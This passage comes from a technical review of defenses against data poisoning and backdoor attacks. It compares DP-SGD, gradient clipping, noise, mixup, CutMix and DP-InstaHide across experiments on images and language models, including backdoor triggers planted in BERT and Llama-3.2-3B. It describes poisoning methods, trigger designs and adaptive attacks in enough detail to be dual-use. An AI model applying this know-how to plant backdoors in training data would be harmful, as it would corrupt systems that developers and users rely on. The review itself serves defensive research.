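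There was no such easy improvement on TREC. With noise at σ = 0.5, the attack still succeeded 72.8% of the time. Noise at σ = 1 stopped the attack but ruined the model's accuracy, which fell to 40%.

Xu and colleagues also tested the two simpler models against a stronger attack, which uses the model's gradients to find an effective three-word trigger. For the movie reviews, one trigger was "unfunny" three times in a row. The convolutional network for Wikipedia entries needed a clipping norm of 10⁻⁷, a hundred times smaller than against the first attack. On TREC, the attack on the convolutional network still succeeded 45.7% of the time when clipping had already reduced accuracy to 60.4%. The right setting therefore depends on the attack, although DP-SGD can be run without knowing what the attack is.

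Private training was also slower. At C = 10⁻⁶ the models needed 28.7 epochs on average instead of 8.9, or about 3.2 times as many. Xu and colleagues describe this as roughly 2.2 times longer, which is right if they mean the extra time. The three TREC models account for most of the increase.

### Backdoors in images

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, tried to explain why earlier studies of DP-SGD disagreed. They used handwritten digits from MNIST and photographs from CIFAR-10. For the photographs, they retrained only the final layers of a network already trained on a much larger collection. The attacker put a small patch on half of the pictures in one class and labeled them as another class. Without a defense, the backdoor worked 98.1% of the time on photographs and every time on digits.

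The results depended heavily on training settings unrelated to the attacker. Stronger noise reduced both accuracy and attack success, but the amount of accuracy lost for a given drop in attack success varied with the optimizer. The effect of the clipping norm changed with the learning rate. A low learning rate with strong noise and a small clipping norm behaved differently from the other combinations. Razmi and colleagues speculate that a model trained this way can hardly learn what ordinary pictures look like but still learns the trigger, which is the same in every poisoned image. If they are right, a badly chosen setting can impair ordinary learning more than it weakens the backdoor.

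The attack's success also depended on the number of poisons. At ε = 1, the attack had no success when the attacker controlled 10% of the class or less, though private training lowered accuracy by about 10%. The attack became effective again as the attacker's share grew. In CIFAR-10, 10% of a class is 500 pictures, or 1% of the training set.

Razmi and colleagues then looked for the loosest privacy budget that would limit this 10% attack to a 1% success rate on CIFAR-10. DP-SGD met this target at ε = 2 with 88.67% accuracy, compared with 91.24% for an undefended model. ALIBI, which adds noise only to the labels, reached 89.53%, also at ε = 2, in less than half the training time. However, it protects only the label of each record, which is a weaker guarantee. The most resistant method overall was PATE, in which a student model learns from the votes of many teacher models, each trained on a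 separate part of the data. PATE worked best without noise, but in that form it has no privacy guarantee.

### A language model with three billion parameters

The most informative test so far of DP-SGD against a backdoor in a language model comes from *Amulet*, a software library for testing how defenses against one risk affect other risks. The model was Llama-3.2-3B, which Meta released in 2024, fine-tuned on 67,349 sentences from movie reviews to classify them as positive or negative. The training used LoRA, a common technique that adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of all three billion original ones.

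The attacker inserted the meaningless string "cf" at a random place in some sentences and gave them a label of their choice. The test covered 6, 67, 673 and 3,367 poisoned sentences, with five runs of each configuration. Unlike the tests by Hong and colleagues, it used stated privacy budgets, ε = 1 and ε = 8.

Even without a defense, six poisons were too few for a reliable attack and succeeded 17.4% of the time on average. With 67 poisons, a thousandth of the training set, the backdoor worked 98.9% of the time. DP-SGD reduced that rate to 3.6% at ε = 8 and 2.0% at ε = 1.

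With 673 poisons, the backdoor survived about half the time (54.7% and 50.2% at the two budgets). With 3,367, it was almost fully intact (97.3% and 98.6%). DP-SGD would therefore have looked like a solution in a test limited to 67 poisons and useless in one limited to 3,367.

Tightening the privacy budget from ε = 8 to ε = 1 lowered the attack's success rate by less than five percentage points where it helped at all, while using ten times as many poisons raised it by about 50. An undefended model trained on clean data classified 95.8% of the test sentences correctly. Private training lowered that accuracy by at most 2.0 points at ε = 8 and by up to 7.6 points at ε = 1, so the looser budget was the better tradeoff against this attack.

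A specialized filter called ONION was also tested against the same attack on the same model. ONION deletes words that a language model flags as out of place, both from the training texts and from the inputs to the finished model. It removed "cf" every time and kept the attack's success rate between 6.8% and 8.3% at every number of poisons, but lowered accuracy by about two points.

DP-SGD did better than ONION against 67 poisons but far worse against 3,367. The trigger in this test, "cf", was easy for ONION to filter out because it isn't a word. A trigger made of ordinary words in a natural order would be harder for ONION to detect, whereas DP-SGD doesn't depend on the trigger looking odd.

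### Why the tests disagree

The table below compares settings from these tests. Hong and colleagues report accuracy losses as a share of the original accuracy, and the other losses are in percentage points.

| Test | Attack | Poisons | Defense setting | Success without defense | Success with defense | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Targeted | 1 | σ = 0.4 with clipping, no ε calculated | 50% | 21% | 15% |
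| Hong and colleagues, Purchase-100 | Targeted | About 5 | C = 0.1, no noise | 100% | Over 94% | 1% |
| Xu and colleagues, BERT on reviews | Backdoor | 100 | σ = 0.01, no clipping | 90.7% | 4.3% | 2 points |
| Xu and colleagues, BERT on questions | Backdoor | 25 | C = 10⁻⁶, σ = 0.1 | 100% | 30.8% | 8 points |
| Razmi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor | 500 | ε = 2 | 98.1% (with 2,500 poisons) | At most 1% | 3 points |
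| *Amulet*, Llama-3.2-3B | Backdoor | 67 | ε = 1 | 98.9% | 2.0% | 6 points |
| *Amulet*, Llama-3.2-3B | Backdoor | 673 | ε = 1 | 99.95% | 50.2% | 6 points |
| *Amulet*, Llama-3.2-3B | Backdoor | 3,367 | ε = 1 | 100% | 98.6% | 8 points |

More poisons always helped the attacker within a single test, but the number of poisons predicts very little about how results differ between tests. DP-SGD stopped 500 poisoned photographs almost completely, while 25 poisoned questions kept nearly a third of their effect. The poisoned share of the dataset doesn't explain this difference either, because the photographs made up 1% of their training set and the questions less than half a percent.

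Some of the difference probably comes from how much of the input the trigger takes up, and some from which parts of the model the training can change. Razmi and colleagues also point to the optimizer, the learning rate and the clipping norm. Because so many factors vary at once, these results can't be used to predict how many poisons DP-SGD would withstand on a new task.

Most of these researchers also chose their settings after seeing how well each one worked against the attack. Hong and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Razmi and colleagues tried many combinations and reported the ones that worked best. *Amulet* is closer to a fair test, because its two privacy budgets are round numbers that a developer might choose for privacy alone.

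None of the attackers in the table designed poisons to get around clipping and noise, unlike Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea in the attack described earlier. The success rates are therefore best read as results for attackers who don't expect DP-SGD.

### Models that write text

All of these tests involve classification, where private training reduces accuracy relatively little. The loss can be much larger when a model has to write an answer. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) studies a different threat, in which someone publishes a language model with a hidden backdoor and later uses the backdoor to extract the data that others fine-tune the model on, but it also reports how DP-SGD affected an eight-billion-parameter model learning to solve mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 14.0% to 4.6% at ε = 100 and to 3.6% at ε = 50, even though privacy budgets this loose provide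 almost no formal guarantee.

*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) found that DP-SGD at ε = 4 reduced the attack's success rate to zero but also removed more than half of the model's gain from fine-tuning. The attacker in that scenario supplies the model's code and can switch DP-SGD off, so the result is better evidence of how much DP-SGD reduces performance than of how well it protects against the attack.

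Clipping and noise together can greatly reduce a model's performance, even when the noise is very light. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studied attacks by the server in federated learning, where many participants train a model together without sharing their data and the server combines their work. The noise was so light that the paper does not call it a practical privacy defense. Even without an attack, clipping and noise cut the model's average score from 7.69 to 3.69.

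*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) suggests a reason why private training that protects against poisoning also makes models less useful. Privately trained models learned a fact only after it appeared several times in the training data, and at strict privacy budgets they didn't learn it even at the highest frequencies tested. They also generated more false statements. In training, a backdoor planted with a handful of poisoned examples resembles a fact that appears a handful of times, so a setting that keeps out one will tend to keep out the other. A backdoor planted with thousands of poisoned examples is more like a widely repeated fact, which the model is more likely to learn.

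Poisoning can also have effects that the usual success rate does not measure. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) poisoned language models to make them reveal secrets from their training data. They found that, at noise levels that kept the models usable, DP-SGD stopped the models from writing out the secrets, but a second attack could still recover them.

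## Whether the protection comes from privacy or from clipping

DP-SGD both clips gradients and adds noise, and its privacy guarantee depends on the two together. When it stops an attack, the guarantee might be the reason, but so might the clipping or the noise by itself. Jagielski and Oprea (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, argued that differential privacy itself is not a defense and that clipping probably explains most of the success. Their argument runs as follows:

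1. A defense should be compared with a model that has no defense.
2. It should reduce the attack's effect without causing "friendly fire", which is harm that the defense itself does to the model's performance.
3. A private algorithm that doesn't clip gradients fails both tests.
4. Clipping without noise, which gives no privacy, often helps.
5. So when DP-SGD stops an attack, the likely reason is clipping.

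The first premise is aimed at a theorem in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) that limits how much a few poisoned examples can change a private model. The theorem compares private models trained on poisoned and clean data, which can be close because both are bad. A developer deciding whether to adopt differential privacy needs to know how a private model compares with a non-private one. Jagielski and Oprea accept that the theorem is useful to a developer who must use differential privacy anyway, for example because of regulation.

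### Vulnerability and friendly fire

Let A be ordinary training and $A_D$ the defended version, and let $D_0$ be the clean dataset and $D_1$ the poisoned one. OBJ measures how well the attack has worked on a model. Jagielski and Oprea define vulnerability as

$$V = \frac{\text{OBJ}(A_D(D_1)) - \text{OBJ}(A(D_0))}{\text{OBJ}(A(D_1)) - \text{OBJ}(A(D_0))}$$

The denominator is the damage the poisons do to an undefended model. The numerator is the gap between the defended model, trained on poisoned data, and an ordinary model trained on clean data. A perfect defense scores 0, and a defense that scores 1 is no better than none. Training is random, so each term is an average over many runs.

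Friendly fire is the probability that the defense raises the loss on some chosen inputs D* by more than a threshold T:

$$FF = \Pr[\ell(D^*; A_D(D_b)) - \ell(D^*; A(D_b)) > T]$$

Here $D_b$ can be the clean or the poisoned dataset, and the experiments used the clean one. Overall accuracy can miss this kind of harm. For instance, a defense that ignores high-loss examples may do well on average but badly on unusual inputs.

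### Privacy without clipping

For the third premise, Jagielski and Oprea used objective perturbation, an older way to train a private logistic regression. It adds a random term to the loss function and then minimizes the result as usual:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; w) + \lambda\|w\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\, b \cdot w$$

The algorithm draws the vector b once, and b tends to be longer when ε is smaller. As ε grows, the random term shrinks and the algorithm approaches ordinary training, so any difference between the two should come from privacy.

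They tested it on synthetic points on a circle and on handwritten 3s and 5s from MNIST. The attacker picks one test input and replaces five training examples with mislabeled copies of it. OBJ is the cross-entropy loss on that input, −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The number of targets per dataset is 100 in the main text but 20 in the appendix.

| Data | ε | Accuracy | Median vulnerability | Middle half of targets | Median friendly fire (T = 0.1) |
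|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.5 | 92.0% | 4.32 | 3.81 to 5.30 | 0.31 |
| Synthetic | 1 | 95.7% | 2.00 | 1.74 to 2.34 | 0.11 |
| Synthetic | 2 | 97.5% | 1.16 | 1.06 to 1.27 | 0.03 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.28 | 10.41 to 88.02 | 0.37 |
| MNIST | 1 | 94.9% | 16.52 | 9.14 to 57.76 | 0.28 |
| MNIST | 2 | 97.2% | 9.23 | 7.07 to 41.87 | 0.19 |

The undefended models were 100% accurate on both datasets. Private training was worse than no defense at every setting, and stronger privacy made both measures worse.

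Jagielski and Oprea also found that the inputs most harmed by poisoning tend to be the ones most harmed by privacy. For each of 100 inputs, they measured how much poisoning raised an ordinary model's loss and how often private models classified the input correctly. The correlation was −0.96 on the synthetic data and −0.83 on MNIST. A likely reason is that both poisoning and random noise can easily push an input across the boundary between two classes when it is already near that boundary.

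### Clipping without privacy

For the fourth premise, they trained logistic regression on the MNIST digits with clipping and no noise, using 20 targets and 25 runs.

| Clipping norm C | Accuracy (95.7% without clipping) | Median vulnerability | Middle half of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 5.67 | 1.09 to 21.06 |
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 1.95 | 0.01 to 5.00 |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 0.24 | −0.50 to 2.08 |
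| 0.4 | 95.3% | 0.94 | −0.57 to 3.50 |

Clipping beat ordinary training on 9 of 20 targets (45%) at C = 0.1, 12 (60%) at C = 0.2 and 10 (50%) at C = 0.4. This is weak evidence, because a clipping norm that had no effect would also win about half the time by chance. The median of 0.24 at C = 0.2 is more encouraging, but a quarter of the targets at that setting scored above 2.

Jagielski and Oprea put more weight on the contrast with objective perturbation, which never scored below 1. But that contrast probably exaggerates how much better clipping is, because the two experiments had different baselines. The undefended model was 100% accurate in one and 95.7% accurate in the other, so the private models were compared against a much higher standard.

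Research on wrong labels that no attacker planted gives mixed support to the premise that clipping keeps any one sample from influencing training too much. *Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?* (Menon, 2020) started from this intuition and proved that it doesn't hold in general. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) found a benefit in practice, in a kind of training that estimates gradients instead of calculating them exactly. With up to 40% of labels corrupted, clipping shortened the gradients of mislabeled examples much more often than those of clean ones and gave higher test accuracy, but the advantage disappeared at 50%.

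### What the vulnerability score leaves open

The numerator of the vulnerability score combines the effect of the poisons on the private model with the effect that private training would have on that input even without poisons. Suppose an ordinary model gives the correct label a probability of 99% when trained on clean data and 97% when trained on poisoned data, while a private model trained on the poisoned data gives it 74%. The vulnerability is then about 14, although all three models classify the input correctly. The score would be the same if the poisons had no effect on the private model and private training alone had lowered the probability to 74%.

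Scores this high are most likely when the attack barely works on the undefended model, because the denominator is then tiny. Jagielski and Oprea note that single poisons had less effect on MNIST because the dataset is larger, which may be why the MNIST scores are so much higher than the synthetic ones. They would reply that a misclassified input is misclassified whatever the cause. That's a fair point for a developer choosing between the two models, but it also means the scores don't show that privacy makes poisons more effective. The attack success rates in most other studies count only wrong answers, so they can improve while cross-entropy gets worse.

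The privacy guarantee was also weak in this test. With five poisons, group privacy lets the probability of an outcome grow by a factor of up to $e^{5\varepsilon}$, which is about 12 at ε = 0.5 and 148 at ε = 1. The guarantee would have been stronger in a test with one poison and a small ε.

Objective perturbation also adds only one random term, whereas DP-SGD adds fresh noise at every step. Jagielski and Oprea mention that this repeated noise could affect the training of a neural network in ways that have no counterpart in logistic regression. Every input in their experiment had length 1, which in logistic regression is enough to keep each example's gradient from being longer than 1. The undefended model therefore already had a limit on each example's influence, and the experiment mostly shows the effect of adding the random term.

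The attack also doesn't represent poisoning in general, because it uses obvious label errors, has no trigger, and doesn't try to get around clipping. Jagielski and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can design poisons to account for clipping, and Jagielski and Oprea leave open how well clipping defends against such attacks.

### Evidence that noise adds something

Several experiments with neural networks suggest that clipping doesn't account for all of the protection. *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (Du, Jia and Song, 2019) came closest to separating the effect of the noise from that of clipping. Du and colleagues mixed pictures of letters into 60,000 handwritten digits and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A network that hasn't learned the letters will reconstruct them badly, which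 makes them easy to detect. They kept the clipping norm at 1 and varied the noise. The table gives their detection scores, where 100 is perfect.

| Letters in the data | Ordinary training | Clipping only | Clipping, σ = 0.1 | Clipping, σ = 1 | Clipping, σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 92.1 | 98.3 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| 5% | 84.3 | 83.9 | 92.2 | 94.9 | 96.8 |
| 10% | 72.2 | 77.8 | 85.6 | 81.9 | 95.3 |

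Clipping accounted for nearly all of the improvement when there were few letters, but most of it came from the noise when there were many. The privacy guarantee can't explain the noise's effect, because 10% of the data is 6,000 pictures, too many for the guarantee to limit their effect much. If their gradients all pointed the same way, their combined push would be more than 500 times the noise even at σ = 5, by the push-to-noise formula. The noise seems instead to have made it harder for the network to learn a varied minority. Letters aren't an attack, though, and poisons that share a trigger are much less varied.

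Studies of federated learning give similar evidence. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, studied attackers who send the server manipulated model updates, which gives them more control than poisoned data would. Clipping each update to length 5 didn't stop the backdoor, but adding a little noise weakened it with little loss of accuracy. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) also found that noise helped. In one test, the backdoor worked 26% of the time with clipping alone and 14% of the time with clipping and noise. The noise in both studies was too weak to provide meaningful privacy.

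Sun and colleagues found that a clipping norm of 3, with no noise, stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. Noise may therefore mainly make up for a clipping norm that is too high. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), clipping mattered more than noise because the attack worked by making a large change to the model.

The same question arises with Xu and colleagues' experiments on BERT, where clipping and noise together beat either alone at the settings they chose. Tighter clipping, at C = 10⁻⁵ with no added noise, stopped the backdoor completely on movie reviews and Wikipedia entries. Its accuracy was two points lower than the combination's on the reviews and no lower on the Wikipedia entries. The short TREC questions were the only case where the combination achieved something neither part could. It kept accuracy at 87.4%, while clipping or noise alone had to reduce accuracy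 to 62% or less to weaken the backdoor further.

Even that comparison wasn't made under quite the same conditions. Xu and colleagues' algorithm adds noise in proportion to C, so the same σ means far less noise when C is tiny. Their "noise alone" results with the noise set to zero are also almost identical to those for clipping at C = 1, which suggests that the "noise alone" runs included loose clipping.

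Hong and colleagues needed strong noise as well as clipping to defend against several targeted poisons, but the noise lowered accuracy so much that it may just have prevented the models from learning much.

### Protection doesn't follow the privacy budget

Jagielski and Oprea are right that even if noise helps, the privacy guarantee need not be the reason. In *Beyond Trade-offs* (2025), a study of federated learning, noise multipliers of 0.1 and 0.2 corresponded to ε above 300 on CIFAR-10. The exact figure depends on the training setup, but a guarantee that loose is meaningless in practice. Hong and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both stopped attacks with noise multipliers in this range or lower, so something other than the guarantee must have protected those models.

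*Amulet* is a better reply to them, because DP-SGD suppressed a backdoor there at ε = 1, a meaningful privacy budget, in a model with three billion parameters. Their negative result therefore doesn't extend to every private algorithm and every model. But this doesn't establish that the privacy guarantee caused the suppression. The attack used 67 poisons, and for a group of that size the guarantee at ε = 1 allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of $e^{67}$. *Amulet* also has no run with clipping alone, so the suppression could have come from either privacy or clipping.

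Razmi and colleagues ran a more direct test, although they didn't present it as one. They kept the noise multiplier at 5.6 and changed only the clipping norm, which doesn't affect the privacy budget. The attack's success rate still changed considerably. Their results with PATE also suggest that the protection doesn't come from privacy alone. The most effective change was to discard any example on which too few teacher models agreed, a rule that provides no privacy by itself. Adding noise to the votes also weakened the backdoor, but it reduced accuracy a lot.

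### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could settle the question by training one network on the same poisoned data in four ways: with ordinary training, clipping alone, noise alone, and both. The noise would need the same absolute size, σC, in both versions that use it. Training each version on clean data too would show how much of the damage came from the poisons and how much from the defense. The researchers would also need to compare versions at equal accuracy on clean inputs, since a model that had learned less could otherwise look better defended. They would need to vary the number of poisons from one to thousands and design attacks against each version.

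If clipping explains the protection, clipping alone should protect the model as well as DP-SGD does. If noise matters in its own right, noise alone should also give some protection, even though it has no privacy guarantee when gradients are unbounded. Researchers could test whether the protection comes from the guarantee by varying C while keeping σ fixed, and adjusting the learning rate so that a smaller C doesn't just slow training. Protection that comes from the guarantee should stay about the same.

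A small version of this experiment would take little compute. Jagielski and Oprea tested a private algorithm without clipping, and clipping without noise, but they did not test DP-SGD with both clipping and noise against the same five poisons.

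## Robust training without privacy: mixing examples, adding noise and simulating poisons

If clipping and noise can stop poisons without a meaningful privacy guarantee, other changes to training might do the same and reduce accuracy less. Researchers have tried blending training images, adding noise to the images themselves, simulating attacks during training, and dropping examples whose gradients resemble no others. Only one of these methods, DP-InstaHide, has a proven limit on a poison's influence, and that limit is too loose to be useful at the noise levels tested.

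### How mixing dilutes a poison

In mixup, the developer draws w training examples at random and averages both the pictures and their labels:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{w} \lambda_i x_i, \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{w} \lambda_i y_i$$

The weights λ add up to 1. An equal mix of a cat picture and a dog picture shows the two overlaid and is labeled half cat and half dog. Papers on this defense write k for the mixing width, but here the width is w and k is the number of poisons.

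CutMix uses a grid M of ones, with a rectangle of zeros that marks where the second picture goes. With ⊙ for multiplying pixel by pixel, the result is

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_i + (1 - M) \odot x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j$$

where λ is the share of the area that comes from the first picture. A related method, cutout, leaves the rectangle black and keeps the original label. MaxUp makes several altered versions of each example and trains on whichever has the highest loss:

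$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_{i,j}), y_i)\Big]$$

All of these began as ways to make models more accurate.

Many clean-label attacks change each pixel by at most 16 of its 255 brightness levels. In an equal mix of four pictures, that change shrinks to 4 levels, and if 1% of the data is poisoned, the other three pictures are probably clean. But the poison also appears in about four times as many training pictures. Mixing can still help because the attacker tuned the change to one particular picture, and because a network's response isn't proportional to the size of the change. If it were, the smaller changes would add up to the same total effect as without mixing.

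Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) suggest another reason in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*. A targeted attack bends the boundary between two classes around a single picture. Mixup discourages this by training the network to change its answer gradually from one example to the next.

### Backdoors

Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *DP-InstaHide*, tested mixup and CutMix on CIFAR-10 against a backdoor triggered by a patch of four by four pixels. When the attacker put the patch on every training picture of one class, an undefended network assigned 98.3% of patched pictures from another class to the attacker's class. Mixup didn't help (99.8%), but CutMix reduced the success rate to 14.1%.

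Mixup fails because every mix that includes a picture from this class contains the patch in the same proportion as the label, so the network can still learn that the patch means the class. CutMix often removes the patch and leaves the rest of the picture, which forces the network to learn what the class looks like. CutMix also raised accuracy on clean pictures from 85.0% to 94.2%, since the undefended network had relied on the patch to recognize the class.

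When the attacker patched only 10% of the class, the backdoor worked 45.6% of the time without a defense, 23.9% with mixup and 7.0% with CutMix. These numbers aren't very stable. The 2020 paper ran the same kind of test four times instead of twenty, and the backdoor worked 36% of the time with CutMix when the whole class was patched.

CutMix also lowered the success rates of two subtler backdoors, from 60% to 10% for a hidden-trigger attack, in which the training pictures don't show the trigger, and from 65% to 15% for a clean-label attack. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes that most training-time defenses remain largely ineffective against clean-label and stealthy backdoors. That seems too pessimistic for these two attacks, although the attackers didn't try to get around CutMix.

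Results for targeted attacks were less consistent. Mixup and CutMix each reduced the success rate of the clean-label attack by Shafahi and colleagues from 80% to 5%. Convex Polytope, a stronger attack that surrounds the target with poisons in the network's internal representation, succeeded 70% of the time with mixup and 50% with CutMix, compared with 95% without a defense.

Some indiscriminate attacks may survive mixing. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) cites a claim that error-minimizing attacks withstand CutMix, cutout and mixup, and concludes that the effect of augmentation on poisoning attacks is unpredictable.

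### Gradient matching and the adaptive attacker

The hardest test in both papers by Borgnia and colleagues was gradient matching, also known as Witches' Brew. The attacker picks a target picture and a wrong label for it, and works out which gradient would train a network to give the picture that label. The attacker then adjusts 1% of the training pictures, by at most 16 brightness levels per pixel, until their gradients point the same way. The adjusted pictures keep their correct labels.

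An ordinary attacker prepares the poisons on a normally trained network, but the adaptive attacker in these tests trained that network with the same augmentation as the defender. The table gives the 2020 paper's figures. The 2021 paper repeats most of them with small differences, such as 5.26% instead of 5% for MaxUp.

| Training | Accuracy | Success of ordinary attack | Success of adaptive attack |
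|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 92.1% | 90% | 90% |
| Cutout | 91.6% | 60% | 81% |
| CutMix | 91.6% | 75% | 60% |
| Two-way mixup | 91.5% | 45% | 72% |
| Four-way mixup | 87.5% | 5% | 55% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 86.1% | 5% | 20% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.01 | 91.3% | 77% | 86% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.05 | 81.6% | 1% | 40% |

Four-way mixup stops nearly all attacks that weren't designed for it, but an attacker who prepares for it succeeds more than half the time. Most of the apparent protection therefore came from the attacker not knowing about the defense. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) explain in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* that an attacker who assumes the wrong training procedure computes the wrong changes to the pictures. They expect most changes to training to have this effect, even a different learning rate. A low success rate for the ordinary attack is therefore weak evidence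 for any specific defense.

The adaptive figures aren't a worst case either. CutMix did better against the adaptive attack than against the ordinary one, but an attacker who knows about CutMix can still use the ordinary attack, which succeeded 75% of the time. Each figure is also an average over only about 20 targets, so differences of around ten percentage points could be due to chance.

Despite the title of the 2020 paper, the two augmentations that stopped the ordinary attack also reduced accuracy, four-way mixup by about five points and MaxUp by about six. Four-way mixup worked less well on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where it reduced the ordinary attack's success rate from 90% to 30% over ten trials.

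### Was the comparison with DP-SGD fair?

In 2021, Borgnia and colleagues compared a success rate of 5% for four-way mixup with 86.25% for DP-SGD, but these figures seem to come from different attacks, which makes mixup's advantage look too large. The 5% is for the ordinary attack, while 86.25% is nearly identical to the 2020 paper's figure for the adaptive attack on DP-SGD. The ordinary attack succeeded 5% of the time against mixup and 77% against DP-SGD, and the adaptive attack succeeded 55% and 86% of the time. With stronger noise, DP-SGD resisted both attacks better than four-way mixup did, but lost another six points of accuracy.

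A bigger problem with the comparison is that it provides little evidence about standard DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient separately. The network used batch normalization, which makes each example's output depend on the rest of its batch, so per-example clipping wasn't possible. The 2021 experiments instead clipped the average gradient of each batch, which offers little protection, as the earlier example with a hundred gradients showed.

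Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, ran DP-SGD with Opacus, a standard library for private training, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. The gradient matching attack succeeded 4% of the time, down from 65%, but accuracy fell from 92.3% to 76.0%. The attacker in this test didn't adapt to the defense. Mixup's main advantage over private training is probably that it preserves more accuracy.

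### DP-InstaHide

An earlier method called InstaHide averaged pictures and multiplied them by random masks to hide private data. Carlini and colleagues soon broke it. DP-InstaHide replaces the masks with Laplace noise, which is random noise whose probability falls off exponentially with its size. Each training picture is then

$$z = \frac{1}{w}(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_w) + \eta$$

where η contains independent noise of scale s for every pixel value. The developer draws T such pictures from a dataset of n and trains on them in the usual way.

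The proof compares the dataset with a copy that lacks one record. A mix leaves that record out with probability 1 − w/n, and then both datasets produce it with the same probability. If the mix does include the record, swapping it for another moves the average by at most 1/w, provided that any two records are at most 1 apart. Laplace noise of scale s turns a shift of 1/w into a change in probability of at most a factor of $e^{1/(ws)}$. Combining the two cases, and multiplying the logarithm by T because the developer releases T pictures, gives

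$$\varepsilon = T \log\Big(1 - \frac{w}{n} + \frac{w}{n}e^{1/(ws)}\Big) \le \frac{T}{ws}$$

with δ = 0. Without mixing, the simpler bound on the right would be T/s. This is the sense in which Borgnia and colleagues say that mixing w pictures makes the guarantee at least w times stronger.

The gain applies to each mixed picture, not to the whole training set. In four-way mixes, a record has a quarter of the influence on each mix but appears about four times as often. Borgnia and colleagues note that adding noise once to every picture, without mixing, gives ε = 1/s. At s = 16/255 that is about 16, while the theorem gives 211 for a set of 50,000 four-way mixes. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a whole training set of mixes is more private than a noisy copy of the original pictures.

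Borgnia and colleagues trained with noise scales from 2/255 to 32/255 and plotted ε for T = n = 50,000, the size of CIFAR-10. For four-way mixing, their formula gives these values:

| Noise scale s | ε |
|---|---|
| 2/255 | 1.1 million |
| 4/255 | 325,000 |
| 8/255 | 10,400 |
| 16/255 | 211 |
| 32/255 | 25 |

At ε = 211, the guarantee allows one record to multiply the probability of an outcome by a number with more than 90 digits. Reaching ε = 1 would take noise of scale 1.1, more than the difference between a black pixel and a white one. Borgnia and colleagues themselves describe the regime that preserves accuracy as low-privacy.

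Even these values are optimistic for real photographs. The proof adds up the differences between two pictures over all pixel values and assumes the total never exceeds 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so a black picture and a white one differ by 3,072 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. If the developer also draws fresh mixes in each of 40 epochs, as is usual with augmentation, T and ε become 40 times larger.

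The method still worked well in tests, where MaxUp combined with Laplace noise of scale 16/255 stopped the adaptive gradient-matching attack entirely. Borgnia and colleagues observe that the theory predicts the success of mixup with noise surprisingly well, because fewer attacks succeeded at settings with a smaller ε. But wider mixing and stronger noise would lower both ε and the attack success rate in any case, and the bound is too loose to explain why the attacks failed.

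### Noise that spares accuracy

Random noise on the training pictures does little by itself unless it is strong enough to hurt accuracy. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, instead look for the largest change to each picture that leaves the network's answer almost the same. Writing ν for the change, they solve

$$\nu_i = \arg\min_{\|\nu\|_\infty \le \zeta} D_{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\nu)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i)\big) - \lambda\|\nu\|_2$$

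The first term measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change, the second rewards a larger ν, and ζ limits the change to any one pixel. After about five epochs of training, the developer computes this "friendly" noise once for each picture, then continues training with the friendly noise and a little fresh random noise added to each picture.

To give a picture a very different gradient through tiny changes, an attacker has to find a spot where the loss rises steeply. Such spots are narrow, so another small change to the picture spoils the attack. Ordinary pictures are less sensitive to such changes and keep most of their value for training.

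Hong, Carlini and Kurakin compared this defense with three others on CIFAR-10. Bullseye Polytope, a refinement of Convex Polytope, attacks a network that the developer retrains. Sleeper Agent is a clean-label backdoor that also matches gradients. Each cell gives the attack's success rate, with the network's accuracy in parentheses.

| Defense | Bullseye Polytope | Gradient matching | Sleeper Agent |
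|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (93.5%) | 65% (92.3%) | 35% (92.4%) |
| DP-SGD | 7% (93.9%) | 4% (76.0%) | 5% (74.8%) |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 96% (90.3%) | 2% (66.5%) | 6% (69.0%) |
| Friendly noise | 10% (90.2%) | 8% (87.6%) | 14% (87.4%) |
| Diffusion denoising | 0% (93.5%) | 9% (86.5%) | 17% (86.0%) |

Friendly noise reduced accuracy far less than DP-SGD did in tests of two attacks on networks trained from scratch, but slightly more attacks succeeded against it. Against Bullseye Polytope, where the developer starts from a trained network, DP-SGD lost less accuracy than friendly noise and stopped more attacks.

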